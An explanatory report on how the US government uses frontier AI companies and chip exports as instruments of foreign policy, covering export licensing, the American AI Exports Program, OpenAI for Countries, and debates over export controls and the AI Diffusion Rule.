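# Frontier AI companies as instruments of national foreign policy

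## How governments act abroad through AI companies

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. They rely on chip designers such as Nvidia and on cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run data centres. Together these firms sell the "AI stack", the layers a country needs to offer AI: chips, data centres, data, models, security and applications. Few countries can build every layer themselves, and since 2025 the United States has used this heavily in its foreign policy. It decides country by country who may buy advanced chips, helps American firms sell abroad, and signs AI agreements with Gulf and Asian governments. In 2026 it also temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

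A company becomes an instrument of foreign policy when a government chooses, shapes or forbids its foreign dealings to advance the government's aims abroad. Some people want American AI spread as widely as possible, while others want strict controls on who gets it. Many foreign governments would like to depend on it less. People in the United States also disagree about whether an AI company may refuse its own government.

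### Economic statecraft and network hubs

Economic statecraft is a government's use of trade, credit, investment and other economic means to get what it wants from other countries. Sanctions are the most familiar form. Much of the older writing looks at pairs of countries in which one relies on the other's oil or grain, has no second supplier, and gives way under pressure. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks instead at the networks that carry money, goods and information across borders.

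In their account, a new bank or website gains most by linking to the places where everyone else already is, so well-connected points gain links faster than the rest, and in time most traffic runs through a few hubs. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, is one. Businesses build hubs to save costs, but a state with legal authority over one can use it for political ends. It can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe all the others. It can also shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more briefly as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

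A hub on home soil is of limited use to a state unless domestic law lets the state give it orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use financial messaging both to monitor others and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could require American firms to hand over information but had no legal means of excluding other states. It does have legal means of denying them AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and unlike earlier export statutes it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

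It is less certain whether AI will keep its hubs. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as rival hubs grew. Farrell and Newman replied that the imbalance reinforces itself, at least in the short to medium term, though they exempted commodities with many suppliers. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes two possible futures for AI. In one, a few frontier companies pull far ahead and an American-led stack gives Washington "unprecedented insight and international leverage", which correspond to the panopticon and the chokepoint. In the other, open-source models stay competitive and many countries can do without the leading companies. Using a chokepoint also gives those who depend on it a reason to look for a way around it. When the US government blocked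 access to Anthropic's Fable model, according to the memo, the main worry abroad was an American "kill switch", and the episode strengthened the case for sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state claims to control.

### The means available

Governments have at least eight ways of acting through AI companies and their suppliers.

- Licences: since November 2026 most exporters need US permission to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).
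- Official sales promotion: the Commerce Department is setting up a national gateway for American AI exports, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) presents to exporters.
- Public finance: the US Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation can back AI sales abroad, though Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance calls such tools difficult to deploy effectively.
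- Summit and other intergovernmental agreements: in November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal with Qatar that allows exports of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars.
- Procurement: in July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). A company that sells one model everywhere may carry its home government's terms to foreign customers.
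- Investment review: since January 2025 US Treasury rules have barred some American investment in Chinese AI.
- Part ownership: the nearest cases among model developers are European. France and Germany supported the 2023 funding rounds of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, reported, though backing a round need not bring control.
- Outright prohibition: the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June 2026, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

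### How a US export licence works

Licensing is the most developed of these means. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use goods, such as advanced American chips ordered by a locally owned data centre company in Malaysia.

The seller first has to find out whether the rules cover the chip. The Bureau sorts goods into numbered classes and answers questions about classification within 14 days. Whether a covered chip needs a licence then depends on where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. Any covered chip going to Malaysia now needs one, because the Bureau considers the country a high risk for diversion, in which chips are passed to someone without a licence to have them. This country-based requirement would not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company were headquartered in the United States and the parties met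 certain reporting requirements. Those reports show the government where chips end up.

The use of the chip can also trigger the licence requirement. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre, wherever it is, will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargo that includes China. The rule is aimed at remote access, the use of chips over a network from another country. If the Malaysian centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security left commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, out of the rule.

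The seller applies, and pays nothing: the U.S. Code (2023) forbids any fee for considering an application. From there the procedure follows a timetable in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*:

1. Within nine days of registering the application, the Bureau approves it, announces that it intends to refuse, returns it, or refers it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application they wish.
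2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. The Bureau treats silence as consent.
3. If they disagree, an Operating Committee takes up the case and its chair decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee that votes by majority, then to a board to which the Secretary of Commerce belongs, and finally to the president.
4. The whole process should end, or reach the president, within 90 days.

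The clock for reviewing an application stops in several situations. One is when the Bureau would otherwise refuse the application and asks the State Department to obtain assurances from the foreign government about how the buyer will use the goods. If the Bureau still intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and this can start a negotiation.

In practice, the Bureau does not keep strictly to its licensing timetable. In fiscal 2023 it handled nearly 38,000 applications, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Early in 2025 officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months. The Bureau also does not always write its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November 2026 rule,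 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The agency that issues a rule may therefore not be the part of government that is steering a company.

An approved licence covers only the goods, parties and use described in the application. The Bureau can attach conditions, inspect the buyer before and after shipment, and revoke the licence without notice. Officials in the reviewing departments told Congress's auditors that the Bureau had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2025). The Bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

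Some conditions raise revenue, despite the ban on application fees and the constitutional ban on export tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that the Trump administration combined a 25% import tariff on certain chips bound for China with a licence rule that requires a security review in the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore enters the United States on its way to China and is subject to the tariff at the border.

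Sharing technology within the United States can also count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens do not count as foreign. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so letting an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa read controlled source code may require a licence, as if the employer had sent the code to the engineer's home country. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rule can apply to what they share within their own offices.

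### Telling an instrument from an ordinary exporter

Almost every seller of advanced technology needs someone's permission, so it would be odd to call them all instruments of foreign policy. Three questions help identify which ones are.

One test is whether the government chose or vetoed the company's counterpart. The evidence comes from licence decisions, country lists and agreements between governments. The Qatar deal easily passes this test because Washington agreed with the Qatari government that the chips could go there.

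A contract's terms reflect the state's aims if they oblige the buyer, for example, to keep Chinese companies out of a data centre or to invest in the United States, but not if they deal only with price and delivery. Checking this requires the text of the agreement, and governments often publish only a summary.

The hardest question is whether the company would have acted differently without the government's involvement, since nobody can observe the deal that did not happen. A company's earlier plans are the best available guide. Axios reported that Anthropic had said, before the controls were lifted, that it would extend access to Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. This suggests that the government, not the company, wanted foreigners kept out. Chip sales to a rich buyer seem different, because the seller wanted the sale anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports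 Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat its export programme as statecraft and stop using it to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless.

A company is clearly an instrument of foreign policy if the government approved the buyer and wrote its aims into the terms, and the company would not have made the same deal alone. If the company would have made the deal anyway, the first two conditions are not enough to establish whether the state gained something with little effort or the company used the state's name to help its own sale.

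### Safety independence

Foreign policy also affects how a company handles the dangers of its own models. This report uses "safety independence" to mean a company's power to decide for itself whom to serve, which uses to refuse, when to withhold a model, and what to disclose and to whom.

Governments can put pressure separately on a company's choice of customers, the uses it refuses, its decisions to withhold a model, and what it discloses. Export controls on a model take away the choice of customers. A government that buys a model can press for exceptions to the company's usage policy, the rules for customers that list the uses it refuses. Government concerns forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, according to Axios. The executive order Trump signed that month encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access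 before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Independence here refers to who makes the decisions, so losing it need not make anyone less safe. A staggered release may be the more careful choice, and a company with all four powers can still use them to release a dangerous model early.

### Main US steps, January 2025 to November 2026

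The US government changed its official term for AI near the end of this period. On 22 September 2026 Trump called for "super intelligence" to replace "AI" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*), and a week later he ordered the change. Elsewhere the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order gives it the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The "SI semiconductors" in a Commerce rule are therefore AI chips. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December agencies were still mixing the two terms, and California's governor had told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

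- 15 January 2025: the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and revokes Biden's AI policy, as he recalls in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.
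- May 2025: the United States and the United Arab Emirates announce an AI partnership during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi.
- 23 July 2025: Trump orders a programme to export the whole AI stack and so "strengthen relationships with our allies", in the words of George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025).
- January 2026: the administration pairs a 25% tariff with a new licence rule for certain chips bound for China.
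- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- Late June 2026: the European Union and several European governments join Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals.
- 30 June 2026: the government lifts its export controls on Fable and Mythos.
- 29 September 2026: Trump changes the official wording from AI to "super intelligence" in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).
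- 15 November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security releases the remote-access rule, which also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2026: the Commerce Department announces the chip agreement with Qatar.

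## The case for spreading American AI through its companies

The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American AI before they settle on China's, and it relies on private companies to make the sales. Trump set up a programme for this in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. Its aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, argued that the United States will keep its lead in AI only if it can sell the technology to its allies.

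Some of the policy's supporters have products to sell. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, often argued that keeping American chips out of a market mainly helps the Chinese firms that fill the gap. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, measured success by how much of the world uses American chips and models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, makes a much fuller written case in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*.

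### Lock-in and standards

Customers that build their systems around one supplier's technology find it expensive to switch. Economists call this lock-in, and the America First Policy Institute expects a lot of it in AI. Its main example is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Researchers and AI developers already know CUDA and have years of code written for it, so a data centre that switched to another make of chip would have to adapt programs and retrain staff. Every new user also gives developers a reason to write tools for Nvidia chips, and those tools attract more users. A supplier that wins a country early could therefore keep it even after a rival's chips became as good.

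Free software can strengthen the effect. PyTorch, the most popular library for building AI models, and LangChain, a framework for AI agents, are both open source. The Institute points out that PyTorch relies on CUDA and that LangChain defaults to OpenAI's tools. A programmer in Nairobi who uses either one is likely to start with American products, even if no American company has marketed to her.

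Technical standards can spread along with equipment. Around 2000, the European mobile phone standard, GSM, was competing with the American one, CDMA. CDMA was the better technology, according to a source the Institute cites, but more companies adopted GSM, which had over 90% of the market by 2014. The Institute wants the American standard to win in AI. But GSM's third-generation successor used a form of CDMA radio, and Qualcomm, an American company, collected royalties on it. American firms stayed in the market even though their standard lost, so Chinese firms may do the same if an American AI standard wins.

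How easily a customer can leave an American supplier depends on the layer of the AI stack. Chips are probably the hardest to replace, although PyTorch can also run on chips from AMD and Huawei. Models are easier to replace. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so a programmer can often switch by changing a few lines of code. The American interface standard therefore makes it easier to leave OpenAI. This gives exporters a reason to sell the whole stack together, since a buyer who might drop a model is less likely to replace a data centre. But even infrastructure contracts can end. France hosted its government Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, which led to years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data. Winter-Levy and Tawil note that France eventually switched to a domestic vendor.

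### Foreign revenue and competition with China

Designing an advanced chip or training a frontier model costs about the same whether the company sells to one country or to a hundred. Sales abroad help pay for research on the next generation. By the America First Policy Institute's figures, American chip companies made about three-quarters of their sales abroad in 2024 and had 50.4% of the world market, while the United States accounted for 19.2% of world demand for semiconductors. The Institute adds that more exports would mean more work for Americans in chip factories, data centre construction and energy.

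These figures cover every kind of chip, including the ones in cars and washing machines. Many of the biggest buyers of AI chips are American. The Institute itself puts the 2026 spending commitments of America's five largest AI infrastructure developers at $660–690 billion. Nvidia would still have plenty of money for research if a few foreign governments bought elsewhere. The revenue argument is more persuasive as a warning that the same sales could help a Chinese chip maker catch up.

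Supporters expect China to take the sales that the United States refuses or neglects. China has been investing in high-tech industries abroad through its Digital Silk Road since 2015. The Institute cites a study in which over 10% of Chinese embassy announcements in 2025 were about cooperation on AI, up from 2% in 2022. Also in 2025, Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, made models from DeepSeek and Alibaba the default on its phones.

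Winter-Levy and Tawil criticise much of the American programme but call its strategic logic sound. China cannot yet export a full stack as advanced as America's, they write, but it can combine the chips it has with other infrastructure and state backing that American firms struggle to match. They fear a version of what happened with 5G mobile networks, with Chinese equipment embedded in critical systems throughout the developing world.

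The Institute also argues that exports with government backing can be more secure. For example, the Secretary of Commerce could require exporters to fit high-end chips with location-verification technology, which would make the chips harder to divert to China. The Institute sees Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain effort, as a way to protect the minerals and parts the exports depend on.

The administration's promises to buyers are in some tension with its promises to Americans. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" and, in his next sentence, of cementing America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI. A foreign minister might like the first phrase but worry about the second. Lock-in benefits the seller by making it harder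 for the buyer to switch, so a buyer who expects it can ask for a lower price or keep a second supplier.

### From executive order to a menu of packages

The American AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI Exports Program, took almost 16 months to get from Trump's order to its first approved packages. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion along the way. The main steps were:

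1. In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked the public how the programme should work, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Comments were due by 28 November.
2. On 1 April 2026 it invited groups of companies, which it calls consortia, to propose export packages. The deadline was 30 June.
3. On 6 July it reported 78 applications, in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).
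4. On 16 November it designated the first 33 packages.
5. On 30 November it was due to open a second track, for groups of companies that already have a particular foreign deal in view.

The packages in the first round are "pre-set": a consortium has to name at least one target country or region, but it does not need a buyer. American officials then offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) contains the detailed rules. Each package has to cover five layers:

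- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or tax administration

The consortium must be able to supply all five layers, though a buyer does not have to take them all. The largest supplier in each layer, by value, must be a member. One member, the "anchor", submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its principal place of business in the United States and experience of selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot be an anchor.

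The rules on American content are flexible. Commerce presumes that a package has enough if at least 51% of its hardware value is American, counting manufacturing, inputs and services in the United States. Some consortia may find 51% hard to reach because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Commerce may still approve a package that falls short, though reaching 51% does not guarantee approval.

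For models, the owner of the intellectual property must normally be at least 51% American-owned and controlled. Open-weight models, which their developers let others download and run, are an exception. A French open-weight model, for instance, could qualify if an American-owned company handled its deployment, security and support. But the programme bars models from any "country of concern", a category in the 2026 defence authorisation act that includes China. Companies from those countries may not be members, subcontractors or local partners either. Their hardware is a partial exception, since the rules on the first layer require a consortium to disclose it.

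Other foreign companies may join a consortium. In exceptional cases, one may be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country and only if the Secretary of Commerce decides this serves the American national interest. The exception gives the programme something to offer governments that want a local company involved.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses the packages after consulting the Departments of State, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. Officials use no fixed scoring formula. They consider whether a proposal follows the rules, advances the aims of the executive order, protects national security and meets suitable cybersecurity standards, and may weigh these differently from case to case. Proposals are generally stronger if buyers in the target market are choosing between American and, say,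 Chinese technology, and American support could influence their choice. Winter-Levy and Tawil complain that Commerce never defines "national interest" or names its priority countries, so companies have to guess.

Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of accepting a proposal as complete, so most decisions would have come by the end of September. It approved a first group of 33 of the 78 proposals in November. Some companies anchor several consortia, so the 33 packages have only 19 different anchors, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

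Salesforce, which sells business software, also has a package on the list. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the package as a combination of the company's own cloud system, data tools from Informatica, and AI agents that use both Salesforce's models and other companies'. An export package can therefore be much more like a software subscription than a new data centre.

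### What designation gives a company

Officials promise a designated company their attention, but it receives one or more of the benefits below only when they judge this to be in the American interest.

| Benefit | What the company still cannot count on |
|---|---|
| Introductions to foreign officials and government advocacy for particular deals | Any specific form of advocacy; Commerce may also support a competing package or a company outside the programme |
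| A place on the official menu and at programme events | A sale, because the foreign buyer makes its own choice |
| Priority review of export licence applications linked to the package | A licence |
| Priority referral to federal lenders and insurers | A loan or insurance, because each agency applies its own standards |

Faster licence review helps most where a sale needs a licence. Until November 2026, companies often needed none to ship chips to Malaysia, so the benefit was worth little there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires a licence for shipments to Malaysian-owned data centres. This makes sales outside the programme slower, which gives the data centres' owners more reason to buy through a designated package.

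Even the America First Policy Institute thinks the incentives are too weak to persuade large AI companies to form consortia and pay for strategic projects. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion available to lend as of September 2025, but its chair planned to use it for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The Development Finance Corporation may invest up to $205 billion over six years, but has never committed more than $12 billion in a single year. The Institute wants the president to reserve up to a quarter of the two agencies' limits, or about $75 billion, for AI exports. That would be small compared with what the largest American companies are spending themselves, but it could matter a great deal to a poorer country that cannot borrow cheaply.

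### The "national champions"

A national champion is a company that a government favours as its country's standard-bearer in an industry. On 15 November 2026, the day before Commerce named the 33 packages, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen American AI companies national champions. The list would include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the Journal's story, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was expected to announce the list, perhaps within a week. For Anthropic, inclusion would be a sharp change in its treatment by the government, which had kept export controls on two of its models until less than five months earlier.

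The Journal may have been describing the announcement that Commerce made the next day. The aims are the same, and the consortia have members besides their 19 anchors. But on 19 November Stan was still treating the champions as companies yet to be named. Commerce has not published a list under that label, so the Journal's unnamed sources are the only evidence for it. The programme's rules do use the term "National Champion Enterprises", but for foreign companies that may take a leading role in packages for their home countries.

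### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI had begun its own version of the full-stack offer before Trump signed the order. It launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data centre venture, and said it would begin with ten projects. The company offers to help a partner country build domestic data centres, to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and to help raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partner would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in American AI infrastructure as well as its own. OpenAI said it would do this "in coordination with the US government".

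That phrase could describe several relationships. It could refer to the government's consent, since OpenAI needs a licence to put advanced American chips in some countries. It could also mean that officials suggest partners or ask for particular terms. OpenAI did not specify which in its announcement, though an offer that brings foreign investment into American data centres fits the administration's aims well.

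OpenAI described the offer as "democratic AI", an alternative to the kind that authoritarian governments would use to gain power. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, where it agreed to help build a large data centre campus. Critics asked what was democratic about that. OpenAI applied the term to how people develop and use AI, and gave as examples people's freedom to choose how they work with it, limits on governments using it to amass control, and free competition. Under this definition, having an elected government is neither necessary nor sufficient for using AI democratically.

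The reply is coherent, but it makes the label hard to check. Outsiders can easily see whether a country holds free elections, but they would need much more information to know whether its security services use a model to watch dissidents, and a government that controls the data centre can withhold it. OpenAI can enforce its usage policy on models it runs itself, provided it is willing to cut off a partner that has invested in its business. Supporters can add that the Emirates would buy AI from someone, and that a Chinese supplier would probably scrutinise their use of it less. This is a reasonable argument for the sale, but it would apply equally to a buyer with no democratic intentions.

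### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

Before the first applications were due, Winter-Levy and Tawil wrote that Commerce still had time to fix the programme. They warned that without changes, it risked taking credit mainly for deals that American companies would have closed anyway. They want Commerce to judge each proposal by its "additionality", meaning whether federal support changes what happens. The first project that officials marketed as part of the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea. It is hard to see why that sale needed federal support, since South Korea is a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry and already has many American suppliers.

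Later events have strengthened the objection. Salesforce says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so much of what its package offers was on sale before Commerce designated it. OpenAI was looking for government partners two months before the executive order. The government's accounting does not separate the sales it caused from those it only assisted. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the department's advocacy with $383 billion in deals across all industries since January 2025, more than five times the figure for the same period under Biden. That is the value of contracts that officials supported, whether or not those contracts would have failed without the support.

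The programme's defenders have a good reply when a foreign buyer wants something only a government can provide. Winter-Levy and Tawil themselves mention governments that want an AI project to fit into a wider relationship with Washington, and foreign banks or utilities that want assurances no supplier can write into a contract. Public finance can also help. The America First Policy Institute cites Matray and colleagues (2025), who estimated that each dollar of Export-Import Bank investment caused $4.50 in additional American exports. That estimate is for exports in general. In AI, the effect is likely to be smaller for Nvidia and Microsoft, which have no trouble raising money, and larger for small suppliers or buyers in poor countries.

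Defenders could also say that the government improves the terms of sales that would have happened anyway, for instance by insisting on better security or on keeping Chinese companies out. This argument supports export licensing more than it supports the programme. The programme requires consortia to describe their security measures and exclude partners from countries of concern, but the government can already set conditions on any chip sale that needs a licence. Official involvement clearly affects the outcome in a case such as the Commerce Department's chip agreement with Qatar, because the government is lifting its own barrier.

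Choosing only deals that need help would create a different problem, because companies often avoid a project for good commercial reasons. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that the deals most dependent on government support are also the most likely to become expensive projects with little use. Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, but the project has reportedly stalled. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* treats it as a lesson in matching supply to real demand, and recommends that officials look for evidence of lasting demand and offer smaller projects where those make more sense.

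The single-deal track should make additionality easier to judge, because its applicants have a specific sale in view and need to supply only the layers that sale requires. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest that officials ask which obstacle is blocking the deal and how federal support would remove it. A company that cannot name an obstacle probably does not need the support.

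## The case for controls and conditions on AI exports

Supporters of export controls often argue both that the United States should deny China the computing power to build and run advanced AI, and that it should make friendlier countries promise something in return for chips. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, treats control and leverage as separate goals that compete with each other and with the promotion of American sales. Control and leverage conflict because a government can use chips to bargain with a country only if it is willing to sell them to that country.

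### Denying chips to China

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models and serve them to customers, and China makes too few. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that China produced between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025. It puts the figure for American vendors at about 11 million, extrapolating from 2023.

A shortage at home also leaves China with fewer chips to sell abroad. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a submission from the Center for a New American Security, argues that export controls have kept most Chinese chips in the domestic market. If so, controls that reduce Nvidia's sales in China may help American companies win customers in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil.

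Among the frontier AI companies, Anthropic has argued publicly for strict controls. In April 2025, its *Securing America's compute advantage* called an American lead in computing power essential to national security. That July, its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still described strict controls as crucial. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted the company's position with those of Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's support for chip controls and Nvidia's opposition both fit their commercial interests. Anthropic uses chips but does not sell them, so the controls do it little harm and hold back its Chinese competitors.

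Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips partly through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This requires access to an American model's answers, which chip controls don't prevent.

Denying exports to a rival can also push it to do more of its own research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to China. It compares firms that relied on restricted goods with firms whose goods narrowly escaped the rule. The affected firms imported much less of the restricted goods, but their research spending rose by 49% and their patenting by 41%. More patents do not necessarily mean competitive products, and an advanced AI chip is much harder to replace than most goods.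 Still, the study suggests that denying exports delays a rival only for a limited time.

Researchers disagree about how well controls worked in the Cold War, when Western governments coordinated them through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and its controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026), Bloomfield and Gordon consider American controls in that period largely successful. Both could be right, since controls can slow an adversary's access to technology without preventing it.

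### Selling on terms

Countries outside China usually want American chips, which gives Washington bargaining power. In March 2025 Anthropic proposed requiring countries to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that countries with a high risk of smuggling would also have to align their export controls with America's and bar their companies from working with the Chinese military. Under these terms, Washington would use its leverage over one country to deny chips to another.

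Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy go further, suggesting that the Gulf states should stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and that Washington could press India to lower trade barriers and buy less Russian oil. The oil demand is unrelated to AI and would not make the exported chips safer. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, stays closer to the technology. It recommends that the United States help important foreign markets pay for computing power and learn to use it, while enforcing strong security standards.

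The security and economic aims of export controls can conflict. In June 2025 the United States agreed to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in a deal over rare earths, metals that China had stopped exporting. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that such trades make controls less credible. Allies that Washington has asked to give up sales for security may wonder whether it will later trade away the same restrictions for an economic concession.

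Bargaining country by country also takes officials a lot of time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that the Biden administration spent months helping broker one deal between Microsoft and G42. They doubt that the State and Commerce Departments could negotiate dozens of agreements at once.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread worldwide. The bureau warned in the rule itself, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that advanced models could help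 non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

The rule put countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips without restriction.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, would still normally be refused.
- All other countries could buy chips up to a national cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips.

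The caps were set in computing power, so newer and faster chips would have used more of the allowance. They covered 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the caps.

Companies that met strict security standards could become "validated end users". With that status, a company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in those 19 countries and no more than 7% in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from a middle-group country could apply for a national version of the status, with a separate chip allowance for each approved country.

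The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies would have needed permission to send a closed model's weights to many countries if its training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could still have deployed such models outside the embargoed countries. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since controlling them would have achieved little. A powerful open model from China could therefore have exempted some closed American models.

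### A worked case: India

India was in the middle group, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected it to reach its cap quickly. The orders in this example are hypothetical, but the limits come from the rule.

1. Three Indian companies apply to import 20,000, 18,000 and 12,000 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes approval and grants the licences, which use up India's 50,000.
2. A fourth company applies for 10,000. The Bureau now has a policy of refusing, even if the company's plans are harmless.
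3. A university orders 1,000 chips. It needs no licence, and the order does not count.
4. India signs an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with America's. Its cap doubles to 100,000, so the fourth company can apply again.
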